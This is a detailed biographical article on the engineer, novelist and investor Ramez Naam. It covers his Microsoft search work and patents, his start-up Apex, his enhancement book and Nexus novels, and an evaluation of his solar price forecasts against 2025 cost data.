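# Ramez Naam: engineer, science fiction author and futurist

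## Career at Microsoft and Apex NanoTechnologies

Ramez Naam is an American computer scientist, novelist and investor who worked at Microsoft for 13 years and later became known for forecasting technology. People read him largely because one of his early forecasts proved right. In a 2011 guest post for *Scientific American*, he argued that solar power was getting cheaper much as computing had, and that it would continue to do so. The economics writer Noah Smith recalls in Noahpinion's *Ramez Naam, futurist, author, and investor* that almost everyone in public debate at the time thought solar was too expensive to be practical. Smith attributes Naam's foresight partly to his experience leading software teams at Microsoft before he wrote about the future.

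Naam came to the United States from Cairo at the age of three. He told Hogg (2012), in *Novel Thoughts*, that he started learning to program at about eight, on a Commodore VIC-20 home computer. He joined Microsoft in 1995 and left to found a small software company, Apex NanoTechnologies, which he was pitching to investors in April 2002. He later returned to Microsoft to work on web search. His first book, *More Than Human*, came out in March 2005 and is about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genes or devices to raise human abilities above the normal range. He was still at Microsoft in November 2007 but had left by 2012. His novel *Nexus* came out in December 2012. It was followed by *The Infinite Resource*, a book about innovation and the environment, in 2013, and by *Apex*, the second of two sequels to *Nexus*, in 2015.

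GeekWire introduced Naam in 2018 as co-chair for energy and the environment at Singularity University, a teaching organisation that the futurist Ray Kurzweil co-founded. In 2021, according to Canary Media's *Ramez Naam and David Roberts go deep on the future of clean energy*, he founded PlanetaryVC, a venture capital firm that backs start-ups in clean energy and farming technology. Naam stopped publishing his newsletter after May 2020 and resumed in April 2026 with a series of essays on AI. In them, he doubts that using AI to build better AI will quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

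### Outlook, Internet Explorer and search

The fullest account of Naam's work at Microsoft is an interview from his time there, *Eric Enge interviews Live Search's Ramez Naam* (Enge, 2007). It followed a press event at which the company presented improvements to Live Search, the search engine it renamed Bing in 2009. Enge's introduction credits Naam with earlier work on the Exchange Server email system, the Outlook email program and the Internet Explorer browser.

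Little else about those first years is on record, and even his rank is uncertain. According to the 2007 introduction, Naam had "worked on teams" for the three products, while a 2018 GeekWire article describes him as "leading teams" on early versions of Outlook, Internet Explorer and Bing. The article accompanies a podcast interview with Naam and gives no dates for this work, so it hardly counts as independent support for the claim that he led teams. There is no such doubt about his rank in search. In 2007 he was Group Program Manager of Live Search, responsible for relevance and for the index, the stored record of the web that a search engine searches.

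A program manager at Microsoft works out what a feature should do for its users, describes it in enough detail for developers to build it and testers to check it, and decides what to drop when time runs short. Program managers do not usually write the product's code. A group program manager leads a team of program managers.

Relevance is how well the pages a search returns match what someone typed. *Web Search Relevance Ranking* (2009), a Microsoft Research publication, defines the problem as estimating how relevant a page is to a query, and reports that commercial search engines combine hundreds of features to do this. A feature is any signal a computer can measure, such as how often the words of the query occur in a page's title.

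A search engine must index a page before it can rank it. Live Search's index had just grown from about five billion documents to about twenty billion. Naam told Enge that this did little for common queries but helped a good deal with rare ones, such as a search for a particular executive whose profile page the old index had lacked. Enge wondered whether the benefit would shrink if the index kept growing. "There certainly are diminishing returns," Naam replied, though he thought the hardest queries would still benefit. The phrase, which is common among engineers, also appears in the title of his September 2026 essay on AI self-improvement.

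Much of the remaining work was guessing what people meant. Search engines had traditionally dropped very common words such as "the", which turned a search for the television show "the office" into a search for Microsoft's Office software. Keeping every "the" would have spoiled other queries, so the engine had to detect when the word was part of a name. Someone who types "fish recipe" will be happier with a page headed "fish recipes". Removing the periods from "C.N.N." correctly gives "CNN", but doing the same to "U.S." gives "us". Live Search also corrected spelling automatically when its confidence was high enough, and offered a link to undo the change. Naam said that almost none of this could be done by hand because queries were too varied.

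Live Search ranked pages with RankNet, a neural network from Microsoft Research. In older systems, people set the weight of each signal by hand, which kept the formulas simple. RankNet learned from examples of pages that did and did not suit a query, and produced a more complicated formula than a person would have written. Naam expected the largest gains on queries where the relation between the words matters, like "hottest temperature in the State of Arizona", and believed that Microsoft was the first to use such a technique in web search. Later biographies say he led teams in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The interview suggests that this meant managing a product that relied on a neural network that researchers elsewhere in the company had invented.

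### The patents

Patent records document Naam's work at Microsoft independently of his own account. Patent Leaderboard's *Ramez Naam* draws on US patent data and lists 25 patents with his name on them, all from his work there. Nearly all concern search. The patent office granted the first in July 2007 and the last in December 2020, long after he had left Microsoft, since applications can take many years to go through.

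Naam is the only inventor on two of the patents. One of these, *System and method for ranking search results based on tracked user preferences* (Naam, 2006), covers a search engine that learns a user's tastes. The software tracks which results the user selects and estimates how satisfied the user was with each. It ignores selections that score below a set threshold. For the others, it stores metadata (descriptive information about the selection) in a preference profile and uses this to adjust the ranking. If a cook kept settling on recipes from the same site, that site might move up the page.

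A related patent by Dai, Naam and Sathe (2008), *Prioritizing search results by client search satisfaction*, describes a system that tracks what a person does with each search result, infers from this behaviour which results were satisfying, and prioritizes those when the person searches again. In the patent's opening claim, the system also stores the query together with those the same person ran just before and after it. People often rephrase a question several times before they find what they want, and the neighbouring queries presumably help to link those attempts.

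Naam's first granted patent, *Machine directed improvement of ranking algorithms* (2007), shared with Brett Brewer, Nicole Hamilton and Oliver Hurst-Hiller, describes a system to help engineers improve ranking algorithms. The system compares the descriptions and scores of two algorithms and uses the comparison to look for a better one. Engineers can replace the procedure that looks for improvements without rewriting the code around it. The three patents do not show whether Live Search ever used the methods they describe.

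Sources give different counts of Naam's patents. HuffPost credits him with "almost 20", the introduction to episode 64 of Carroll's podcast gives 19, and The Org's *Ramez Naam* gives "more than 20". Each figure was right at some point. Naam received his nineteenth patent in September 2012, his twentieth in June 2013 and his twenty-first a month later. By the time of Carroll's episode in 2019 he had 24, so its figure had been out of date for six years, which suggests that somebody copied an old biography.

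The Org adds that Naam wrote many of the patents with Bill Gates, while the introduction to Liebreich (2020), in *Ep12*, says "some". Patent Leaderboard lists every inventor for 15 of the 25 patents, and Gates is not among them. It shortens the lists for the other ten, which are mostly large group efforts with senior Microsoft researchers, so Gates could be an unlisted inventor on at most ten. "Some" is therefore quite possible, but "many" would require Gates to be on most of those ten.

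### Apex NanoTechnologies

Software for molecular design lets a chemist try out a molecule before making it. The user specifies an arrangement of atoms, and the program calculates the forces between them to predict the shape the molecule will settle into, or what will stick to it. MIT Technology Review's *Nanotech by the Numbers* (2002) describes a physicist at Nanomix, a Californian company, who was designing a fuel tank for hydrogen. He warmed a simulated sheet of boron and nitrogen atoms from 50 to 80 kelvin, both extremely cold, to see whether the hydrogen molecules on its surface would come loose, and they stayed attached.

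The many methods for such calculations range from quick and rough to accurate and very slow, and a method that suits one kind of molecule can give nonsense for another. Choosing among them takes training that most working chemists do not have.

Apex meant to fill that gap. Fox (2002), in *Nanotech startups demo new products to VCs*, reported on a conference in Mountain View, California, where young nanotechnology companies pitched to investors. Naam, as chief executive, announced a "major breakthrough in molecular modeling software". Apex had built its product around an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The chemist would describe the problem in ordinary chemical terms, and the system would pick the algorithms. Built In Seattle's undated directory entry, *Apex Nanotechnology*, fits this description. It calls the product an "Artificial intelligence guide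 for computational chemistry" and lists a staff of three.

Nanotech Project's *Apex Nanotechnologies*, part of an inventory of companies in the field, confirms a Seattle address and lists the firm under tools and instruments. None of these sources gives a founding date, a customer, an investor or a sum of money raised, and there is no record of how the company ended. The chief executive claimed the breakthrough while describing his own product to people from whom he was seeking money, and no outside test of the software supports the claim.

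In *About Ramez*, Naam calls Apex the world's first company devoted entirely to software tools for speeding up molecular design. That is hard to accept as it stands. Fox's report describes Apex as "going after" the molecular modelling market, which suggests the market already existed. Mark Sims, who ran a rival firm called Nanorex, notes in *Molecular modeling in CAD* that chemists and biologists had long used modelling programs. In late 2004, Choi (2004) described another company, Accelrys, in *Nano World* as a leader in modelling and simulation software for nanotechnology. Naam does not explain his claim, which may rest on the word "entirely" or on a narrow sense of "design".

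The biographies also differ on when he ran the company. The Org and Munk Debates' *Ramez Naam* describe him as running Apex "simultaneously" with his work at Microsoft. Angry Robot Books' *Ramez Naam*, from the publisher of his novels, describes him as chief executive of Apex "before returning to Microsoft". Naam's account to Liebreich matches the publisher's. He said he had quit Microsoft once, founded a start-up and written his first book before returning for a "second stint", working on what became Bing. This version is better because it comes from Naam directly and in some detail. The Munk Debates text matches the biography on his website almost word for word, but has "simultaneously" where the website has "also", so an editor may have changed the word.

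Independent evidence narrows the dates but doesn't quite prove the order. Fox has Naam heading Apex in April 2002. In Khan (2021), the writer Razib Khan recalls Naam leading a team at Microsoft in 2003 and "moonlighting as a writer", though Khan wrote this 18 years later. The patent office published Naam's application on tracked preferences in January 2006. It normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing, so he would have been working on search at Microsoft by the middle of 2004. If these dates are right, his full-time work on Apex ended no more than about two years after the Mountain View pitch, and may have ended within one.

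### From software to writing

No source gives the year Naam finally left Microsoft. Thirteen years of continuous work from 1995 would put his departure in 2008, or in 2009 or 2010 if his time at Apex is excluded. The later dates seem more likely because the break is well supported and Microsoft's page for a talk on Naam's *The Infinite Resource* also says he worked there for 13 years.

He had already been moving towards writing for some time. *More Than Human* came out while he was working on search. He told Liebreich that in 2007 or 2008, a holiday on a littered beach in Mexico made him wonder how serious climate change was and what he should do about it. He began reading everything he could find on the subject, which led him to plan another book.

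Naam brought some of his habits of thought from Microsoft to this new work. He told Liebreich that engineers there designed software on the assumption that computing power, memory and bandwidth would cost half as much in two years, a version of Moore's Law. He told GeekWire he had learned that a good tool can spread to billions of people. When Tercek asked in *Q&A with Ramez Naam* what his career had taught him about environmental problems, Naam started with management, saying that anyone who manages a large number of people learns how much depends on incentives and what happens when an organisation rewards the wrong behaviour.

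By the time Gizmodo spoke to him at WorldFuture 2012, a futurists' conference, Naam was spending his time lecturing and writing. *The Infinite Resource* and *Nexus* were forthcoming.

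## Human enhancement in More Than Human and the Nexus novels

Naam's first novel, *Nexus*, is about human enhancement, which he had been arguing about since *More Than Human* in 2005. Enhancement goes beyond treating illness. A steroid, for example, is a therapy when a doctor prescribes it for a disease and an enhancement when a healthy sprinter takes it. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their minds, bodies and lifespans. Some transhumanists go further and think humans should remake their nature. The definition in Campbell and Walker (2005) covers both them and those who think humans should be permitted to do so. Naam argues that enhancement should be permitted and that individuals and families should decide whether to use it.

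Naam recalls in BookBrowse's *An interview with Ramez Naam* that the idea for the book came to him in 1999. A friend predicted that people would have electrodes in their heads within ten years. Naam scoffed and thought 50 or 100 years more likely. Later that year, researchers at Duke University reported that a rat had moved a robot arm through electrodes in its brain, and he learned that a paralysed man in Atlanta could control a computer in much the same way.

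### From healing to enhancing

In *More Than Human*, Naam usually starts with a patient and follows the treatment to the point where a healthy person might want it. The first chapter's patient is Ashanti DeSilva, a four-year-old with two broken copies of a gene that immune cells need to survive. In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health took some of her blood cells, used a hollowed-out virus to insert working copies of the gene, and put the cells back. Within six months her immune cell count was normal. Naam credits the gene therapy with her survival, but she never stopped taking a drug that replaces the enzyme the gene normally produces, so her case alone cannot show how much the new genes contributed.

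He then turns to EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Anaemic patients had to inject it three times a week. In 1997 Jeffrey Leiden's team at the University of Chicago used a virus to give mice and monkeys an extra copy of the EPO gene, although their two existing copies already worked. Red cells rose from 49% to 81% of blood volume in the mice and from 40% to 70% in the monkeys. The effect of a single injection lasted a year in the mice and twelve weeks in the monkeys. Red cells carry oxygen, so a treatment for anaemia might also help a marathon runner, though blood that thick brings a risk of clots.

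Later chapters take the same approach to ageing, memory and the brain. Changing one gene had doubled the lifespan of a tiny worm, and mice engineered during Alzheimer's research learned some tasks five times as fast as ordinary mice. PopMatters' *More Than Human* recounts how Johnny Ray, the man in Atlanta, imagined moving his hand while an electrode picked up signals from a few nearby neurons and a computer moved the cursor to match. Naam then discussed the possibility of healthy people sending each other feelings and ideas as easily as email.

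Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *More Than Human*, pointed out that Naam claimed no training in biology and did not soberly assess which of these changes were likely. Naam also makes some factual errors. The first chapter credits the 1986 Nobel Prize to Stanley Cohen, the Stanford geneticist who helped found genetic engineering, but a different Stanley Cohen won it.

### The case for individual choice

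Naam begins his case for keeping enhancement legal by claiming that "scientists cannot draw a clear line between healing and enhancing", so a ban on one would cripple the other. In *Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Lin and Allhoff replied with the puzzle of the heap. Nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, but a heap still differs from a single grain. They also thought a line could be drawn, since therapy restores the functioning typical of the species and enhancement goes beyond it. A government could also allow the research and restrict only some of its uses, as sports bodies do with steroids. This seems right and weakens Naam's claim considerably, since doctors could give EPO genes to kidney patients while cycling teams remained barred from using them.

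His practical argument holds up better. He argued that people badly want to be healthier, cleverer and longer-lived, so a ban would be about as ineffective as the American War on Drugs. In his blog post *Risks of Prohibition*, Naam predicted a black market with higher prices, careless sellers and no long-term safety studies. Lin and Allhoff answered that laws against murder and speeding do not stop those either, and nobody proposes to repeal them. This rebuts the idea that a ban is pointless if some people break it. It is a weaker reply to Naam's claim that the ban itself does harm, since outlawing murder does not create a more dangerous kind of murder. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on the enhancement and on how easily people could make it in secret.

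He also argued on grounds of liberty that in a democracy people, not the state, should decide what happens to their own minds and bodies. Children are the hard case because their parents would choose for them. Naam compared genetic enhancement to music lessons and good schools. Center for Bioethics and Culture's hostile *Book Review of More Than Human by Ramez Naam* (2005) objected that a child can't quit genes the way they can quit the piano. Naam's answer was that children could change their genes again once they grew up. This relied on a technology that did not exist, and it is hard to see how it would undo traits that had shaped someone's whole childhood.

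Naam told BookBrowse that enhancement would bring "many goods and some ills", as cars and antibiotics had, and that society would have to find solutions to the ills. PopMatters' reviewer asked who would decide when a life-extending treatment was safe, at a time when companies were pulling approved drugs off the market. Naam's defence of "informed decisions" leaves this question open, because somebody must first run the trials and publish the results. Much of a drug regulator's job is to make sure that happens.

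Naam responded to concerns about inequality by arguing that prices fall. Laser eye surgery had become much cheaper as more clinics offered it, and he expected the same of enhancements. The political scientist Charles T. Rubin objected in *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (2006), an essay in The New Atlantis, that nobody will be content to wait for a longer life to get cheaper. Naam still used the argument in a 2015 talk, saying that mobile phones had spread so fast and so cheaply that they erased most worries about a digital divide. Phones are good evidence about prices, but Rubin's objection still stands, because people can safely wait a few years for a phone, while some people waiting for a life-extending treatment would die before they could afford it.

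### Two expectations, twenty years on

The *Los Angeles Times* review, which Naam reproduces on his website, said brain implants could evolve "in a few years" into direct connections between brains. That was far too early. In March 2017 Naam described the state of the art to the podcaster Kent Bye in *The Future of Invasive Neural Interfaces Uploading Consciousness with Ramez Naam*. An experiment at the University of Washington had sent one crude command between two men, neither of whom had an implant. One professor watched a video game and thought about shooting. A cap on his scalp picked up the signal, and a magnetic pulse to a colleague's head a mile away made the colleague's finger twitch on the fire button.

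Naam now expected that for another 10 to 20 years only patients would have brain implants, and so far he has been right. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its device. It lets them control computers by thought, as Johnny Ray did with a much cruder implant.

Publishers Weekly's review of *More Than Human* reported that gene therapy for weight control "isn't that far off", since it already worked in animals. By 2025 millions of people were losing weight with another new biotechnology, a class of drugs, such as semaglutide, that imitate a gut hormone. Most users inject them every week, an inconvenience Naam had hoped gene therapy would remove.

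Gene therapy has done much better at repairing single faulty genes. In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene edit designed for him alone. Naam had come to expect this pattern. In *Enhancing Humans, Advancing Humanity*, Naam (2015) told a San Francisco audience that changing one gene can prevent some hereditary diseases, while raising intelligence or lifespan would require fine-tuning hundreds. This was a large retreat from his view in 2005, when he took single-gene changes in mice as a sign that the same techniques could enhance people. He still favoured editing embryos to eliminate the worst inherited diseases.

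### The Nexus trilogy

Rubin also complained that Naam gave no systematic thought in *More Than Human* to what a bad person might do with these technologies. An implant that could switch sexual desire on and off would interest pimps, Rubin wrote, and armies might want one that induced rage. The Nexus novels are largely about people who misuse such technologies.

The Nexus novels begin in 2040. Nexus is an illegal party drug made of particles that enter the brain, attach to neurons and assemble themselves into tiny machines. The machines pass signals between users' brains, so people who take it together can faintly sense each other's minds until it wears off. Kaden Lane, a doctoral student in San Francisco, and his friends work out how to get data and instructions in and out. They build a virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software, on top of the drug and install an operating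 system much like Linux, as Boing Boing's *Nexus* (2012) describes. Their version, Nexus 5, is permanent and lets them run programs in their own heads and link minds far more strongly. Naam admitted to Bye that the self-assembling particles were "a nice hand wave" and that nobody knew what it would take to make them.

Governments have reason to be afraid, since people have already used similar technology to control others' minds, with disastrous results. The authorities have responded with severe restrictions while using the same tools to enhance their own agents, according to an NPR essay carried by Michigan Public (2016). In the United States, the Emerging Risks Directorate, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is responsible for suppressing the technology. Its agents catch Lane's group and blackmail him into spying on Su-Yong Shu, a brilliant Chinese neuroscientist.

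Lane wants everyone to have Nexus because he fears what governments would do with it if they alone controlled it. Complete Review's *Nexus* quotes him as reflecting, "If only the elites have access, it's a dystopia." At the end of the first book, he gives the whole world the instructions for making Nexus 5.

Much of this dramatizes ideas from *More Than Human*. The ban has created a black market, and when Lane visits it in Bangkok, he concludes that legal products would be safer. The shared minds Naam imagined in 2005 appear among Buddhist monks, who reach a similar state through meditation. He based these scenes partly on a ten-day meditation retreat in Thailand and a rave at Burning Man. In *Nexus and Cory Doctorow's Homeland Tie for the Prometheus Award*, Naam said he also wrote the books to explore censorship, surveillance and the state's use of force outside the law.

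In *Crux*, set six months after Lane released Nexus, terrorists are using it to turn people into assassins. The US government secretly runs one of the terrorist groups to frighten the public away from the drug. Lane has kept a hidden back door in the software that lets him enter any user's mind, and he uses it to stop the worst abusers. A rich philanthropist named Shiva wants the back door so that he can manipulate governments into protecting the environment and helping the poor, but Lane refuses to give it to him. Lane gave Nexus away so that no small group could control it, yet he now has more power over other people's minds than any government, a problem that the 2005 argument for individual choice does not address.

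The later books also explore mind uploading, which means running a human mind on a computer. Shu's body dies in *Nexus*, but a copy of her mind survives on a machine belonging to the Chinese government. Her husband gives her scientific and code-breaking problems to solve. With no body and no contact with other minds, she slowly goes mad. She escapes by using the Nexus in her daughter's brain to take over the girl's body, and in *Apex* she tries to seize the world's electronic systems and remake the world. The title *Apex* refers to the books' posthumans, people whom technology has carried beyond ordinary human limits, not to Naam's old company.

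Shu is dangerous because of what her captors did to her, which makes her a different kind of threat from a machine that was never human. Naam himself thinks uploading is possible in principle but very remote. He told Bye that any foreseeable method would require slicing the brain extremely finely, and that he did not want to be the first test subject.

### Reviews and awards

Reviewers of *More Than Human* tended to like its science more than its advocacy. The *Los Angeles Times* called it "a terrific survey" but doubted that it would sway anyone who opposed enhancement on moral or religious grounds. Naam (2005) relayed this criticism to his readers in *Interview with Me Online*. The World Transhumanist Association gave him its H.G. Wells Award for Contributions to Transhumanism in 2005, according to his Angry Robot Books biography.

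Critics disagreed about whether the action helped the ideas. Boing Boing found *Nexus* "superbly plotted", and the reviewer in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* loved *Crux*, especially its brain science. M.A. Orthofer of the Complete Review gave *Nexus* a B-minus in 2016, complaining that it had "B-movie carnage" and far too little about how people might abuse the drug. The second complaint is fair to *Nexus* but much less fair to the trilogy, since abuse is the main subject of *Crux*. In his 2015 review *Akciódús buddhizmus*, the Hungarian critic Máté Pintér admired Naam's sense of proportion but gave *Nexus* five out of ten. He found the characters flat and thought 250 pages would have been enough, instead of nearly 450.

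Most of the honours came in 2014. The Libertarian Futurist Society (2014) announced a tie for its Prometheus Award for best novel between *Nexus* and Cory Doctorow's *Homeland*, and *Crux* was a finalist. *Nexus* was also one of six books shortlisted from 121 submissions for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, which went to Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*. Naam was a finalist that year for the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer, according to IEET (2014), a technology think tank of which he was a fellow.

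*Apex* won the Philip K. Dick Award, a prize for science fiction first published in the United States as a paperback. *Philip K. Dick Award Winners For 2016* (2016) records that the award was announced on 25 March 2016 at Norwescon, a convention near Seattle. The organisers call it the 2016 award, but some sources date it to 2015, probably because it covered books published that year.

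## Energy forecasts, The Infinite Resource and teaching

The reading Naam began after his holiday in Mexico led to *The Infinite Resource* (2013), in which he asks how nine or ten billion people could live well on a planet with limited farmland, fresh water and room for pollution. His answer starts from a difference between materials and ideas. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but a million farmers can use the same irrigation method and some of them will improve it, so Naam calls innovation the one resource that grows with use.

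*The Power of People*, a review of *The Infinite Resource* in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, highlights some of Naam's examples. Feeding one hunter-gatherer took about 3,000 acres, while modern farming feeds a person on less than a third of an acre. A melted-down iPhone would sell for only a few cents, because nearly all of its value lies in the design.

Naam accepted that physical limits exist but thought most were a long way off. In *The Limits of the Earth, Part 2*, which he adapted from the book for *Scientific American*, he pointed out that farms turn less than 0.1% of the sunlight reaching them into food, compared with a theoretical limit of about 13%. The energy needed to desalinate a gallon of seawater had fallen almost tenfold since 1970.

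Climate change worried Naam most, and he did not trust the market to address it unaided. Someone who burns coal pays for the coal but not for the damage it causes, which he put at $55 to $250 per ton of carbon dioxide. He proposed a carbon tax that would stay at zero for five years so that businesses could prepare, then start at $10 a ton and rise to no more than $100. The government would return the revenue to the public in equal shares. He expected the tax to make solar and wind power cheaper, since more customers would mean bigger factories and more money for research.

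Part of his evidence was that the average American used slightly less energy than in the 1970s, although output per person had doubled. Naam conceded that moving the dirtiest US factories to China partly explained this, but replied that energy use and emissions were also growing more slowly than output worldwide, where moving factories between countries doesn't remove them from the total. That is a good answer, but worldwide emissions were still rising and reached a record in 2012. He had a better example in sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. US emissions of it had fallen by more than half since 1970 while the economy grew, which he credited to laws against pollution.

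Reason's reviewer thought Naam had overlooked property rights, arguing that people take better care of fish stocks they own. Ownership may work for fisheries, but nobody can fence off a share of the atmosphere, so a tax seems more practical for carbon.

### The 2011 forecast

All of this depended on clean energy becoming cheap, and Naam had already tried to estimate how soon it would. His March 2011 article, *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, began with US government data showing that the price of solar panels had fallen from $22 per watt of capacity in 1980 to under $3, an average drop of 7% a year. He assumed that the price would keep falling at that rate, which would bring it to about 23% of its starting level after 20 years, or just over 50 cents a watt.

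He assumed that the rest of a solar installation would get cheaper at the same pace as the modules. On that basis, solar power in an average US location would match the retail electricity price, 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, in about 2020. By 2030 it would cost half as much as coal power did in 2011.

Modules reached 50 cents in 2015, about 15 years early. In *Is Moore's Law Really a Fair Comparison for Solar?* (2015), Naam noted this with some satisfaction but also listed his mistakes. The price of the rest of the installation had not fallen as fast as the price of the modules, and he had left out storage. He had also compared solar with the retail price of electricity, which includes delivery to homes, but a power plant competes with the wholesale price of 6 or 7 cents.

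The last mistake affects the 2030 forecast. Ten more years of 7% annual declines would lower the price from 12 cents to just under 6, so he seems to have used the retail price as the price of coal power. By that generous standard, the forecast came true early. In 2025, the average new large solar plant in the United States produced electricity for 6.2 cents, or a little over 4 cents in 2011 dollars.

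### Time and production

Naam had compared solar with Moore's Law, which ties progress in computing to the passage of time. In April 2015, the Council on Foreign Relations paper *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* objected that solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, not as time passes. If production stopped for five years, a forecast based on time would still show prices falling.

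Economists describe the production version with a learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total amount ever produced doubles. This relationship is called Wright's Law, after an engineer who found it in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. With a learning rate of L, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ. Solar modules have a learning rate of about 25%, so three doublings would cut the cost of a $1.00 module to $1.00 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 cents.

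Those three doublings require eight times the original cumulative production, and each one takes twice as much new production as the last. This is a form of diminishing returns, an idea Naam later applied to AI research. Prices can still fall steadily if production grows exponentially, as the Council on Foreign Relations acknowledged in a footnote. For example, if total production doubles every three years, a 25% learning rate means prices fall by about 9% a year. The two methods give different forecasts when growth speeds up or slows down. Solar boomed after 2011, which helps to explain why a forecast based on the calendar was too cautious.

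Naam's 2015 solar forecast used a learning rate of 16%, which was far too low. He had compared US prices with solar capacity in the United States alone. Solar hardware comes from a global industry, so he should have used global capacity, which had doubled fewer times over the same period. Dividing the same price fall among fewer doublings raises the learning rate to 36%. Naam explained and corrected the error in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)*.

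### How the 2020 forecast has done

For the 2020 essay, Naam plotted seven series of solar electricity prices, covering the world, the United States, China and India, against global capacity. All seven lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with learning rates of 30–40%. He chose the cautious figure of 30% because prices had fallen partly through lower borrowing costs and developer profits, which could not keep shrinking forever.

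The world then had roughly 600 gigawatts of solar capacity. Naam predicted that costs would fall by 30% with each doubling of capacity, so they would roughly halve after two doublings, at 2,400 gigawatts. He used the International Energy Agency's (IEA) assumption that capacity would grow by 16% a year, and so reach that level in about 2029, though he suspected it would grow faster.

It was much faster. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives a total of 2,393 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That makes 2025 a fair test of Naam's price forecast, which was too optimistic. The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants, adjusted for inflation, fell by 36%, from 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2019 to 4.4 cents in 2025. Naam had expected a fall of about 50%. Over two doublings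 of capacity, the actual fall is a learning rate of about 20%, the rate the IEA had used in 2019 and Naam had criticized as far too low.

His forecasts for particular places were also too low, even after allowing for US inflation of roughly a quarter since 2020:

| Forecast for 2,400 gigawatts | In 2025 money | New plants in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny places with cheap land, labour and loans: 1–2 cents | 1.2–2.5 cents | India 3.5, China 3.6, Brazil 3.7 cents |
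| California: 2.5 cents | 3.1 cents | US average 6.2 cents; cheapest 5% of US plants, 4.1 cents or less |
| Northern Europe: 4–5 cents | 5–6.2 cents | Germany 6.5 cents |

Germany came close, but the sunny countries did not. Even in Brazil, only about one in twenty new plants produced power for less than 2.6 cents.

Most of the forecast's error came from factors other than construction cost. The cost of building a solar plant fell by 45% between 2019 and 2025, from $1,217 to $667 per kilowatt, close to the half he predicted. But a solar plant has no fuel to buy, so almost all of its lifetime cost comes at the start, and the owner usually has to borrow. Construction got 6% cheaper in 2025 alone, yet the electricity cost the same as in 2024 because borrowing had become more expensive and new plants produced slightly less power for their size. DW's *Plunging solar prices spell bright future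 for renewables* reported that some analysts had already questioned in 2020 whether a learning rate could apply to the total cost of solar or only to the cost of construction.

Naam was nevertheless right that the IEA was too pessimistic. It had expected solar power in the United States, India and China to cost more than 5 cents on average in 2030. The simple average for the three countries was already about 4.4 cents in 2025, though Naam's method gave a figure below 2.5 cents for 2030.

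He also predicted average prices of "a penny or two" in sunny regions by 2030 or 2035, which is still possible. IRENA projects that construction costs will fall by another 47% by 2035. If the cost of electricity fell by the same percentage, India's 3.5 cents would become about 1.8. But it has not fallen in proportion to construction costs since 2019, and module prices fell recently in part because Chinese manufacturers sold at or below cost, which they cannot do indefinitely.

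### Storage, grids and batteries

Naam acknowledged in 2020 that modules make up only about a third of the cost of solar electricity. The rest is the cost of land, labour, cabling and other equipment. Even the full cost of a plant excludes the cost of delivering power at night or carrying it to distant customers.

Dardour and colleagues estimate the cost of storage by pricing solar plants with enough batteries to supply steady power around the clock with 95% reliability. At very good sites, this cost fell from more than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to just under 8.5 cents in 2025, nearly twice the average for solar alone. Naam noted that German solar panels produce a fifth as much in December as in June, a seasonal gap that batteries running for a few hours cannot fill. He expected wind, hydropower, nuclear power and long-term storage to fill it.

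Grids have become a separate problem, and learning rates don't predict how long planning approval will take. PV Tech's *IRENA* attributes a rise in US solar costs, from 5.9 cents in 2023 to 7 cents in 2024, to slow permits, delays in connecting plants to the grid and more expensive equipment other than modules.

Naam's forecast for batteries was more accurate. In 2013 he observed that the price of lithium-ion batteries had fallen about tenfold between 1991 and 2005, while solar cells typically took 15 years to fall threefold. He wrote that storage would improve faster than solar if this continued, and it did. By 2025 a large battery that could run for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, 95% less than in 2010, while the cost of solar electricity had fallen by 89%. He had also hoped for metal-air batteries, which could in theory hold ten times as much energy, but most of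 the progress came from improving ordinary lithium-ion ones.

Cheaper storage matters for Naam's boldest claim, that building new clean power would become cheaper than running existing coal and gas plants. The Energy-Storage.news article *IRENA* reported in May 2026 that combined wind, solar and storage projects could now compete with the running costs of existing fossil fuel plants in several economies. Naam had written that such prices would bankrupt the remaining coal plants in a purely open market. Few electricity markets are that open, and coal still supplies nearly half of China's power.

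### Singularity University

Naam taught much of this material as a co-chair at Singularity University. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008 to teach business people and officials about fast-improving technologies through short courses and conferences. It is not an accredited university and awards no degrees. It was first based at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In a blurb reproduced by the University of Chicago Press, Diamandis called *The Infinite Resource* "an amazing book".

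Gray Area, an arts organisation in San Francisco, describes Naam as lecturing there on energy, environment and innovation. He also spoke at the institution's events abroad. Naam says he used a 2017 talk at its South Africa summit to explain how solar, wind, storage and electric vehicles were disrupting established industries.

He no longer holds the post. *Advancing Humanity* (Pupic, 2019) called him co-chair in May 2019, but a later biography from XPRIZE, which runs technology competitions, calls him the "former Co-Chair". Several undated conference pages still list him as co-chair. The XPRIZE biography also calls him a founding faculty member, which is doubtful because the author's note to his 2011 article lists a fellowship at a think tank but does not mention Singularity University, then about three years old.

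He has continued to give energy talks elsewhere. Naam's *Speaking* lists one for TED Countdown, a climate series, called "Clean Energy Will Win, If We Get Out of the Way and Build". The title reflects a change since 2011, when he wrote mainly about the price of solar panels. Most of the recent talks listed are about AI.

### Climate investing

By 2018 Naam was also an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. MoxieTalk lists him as a board member of the investor group E8 Angels and as the leader of a syndicate on the website AngelList, where other people could invest alongside him. He also advised the New Energies division of the oil company Shell. He therefore stood to gain from the changes he was forecasting, although anyone can check the forecasts against public data.

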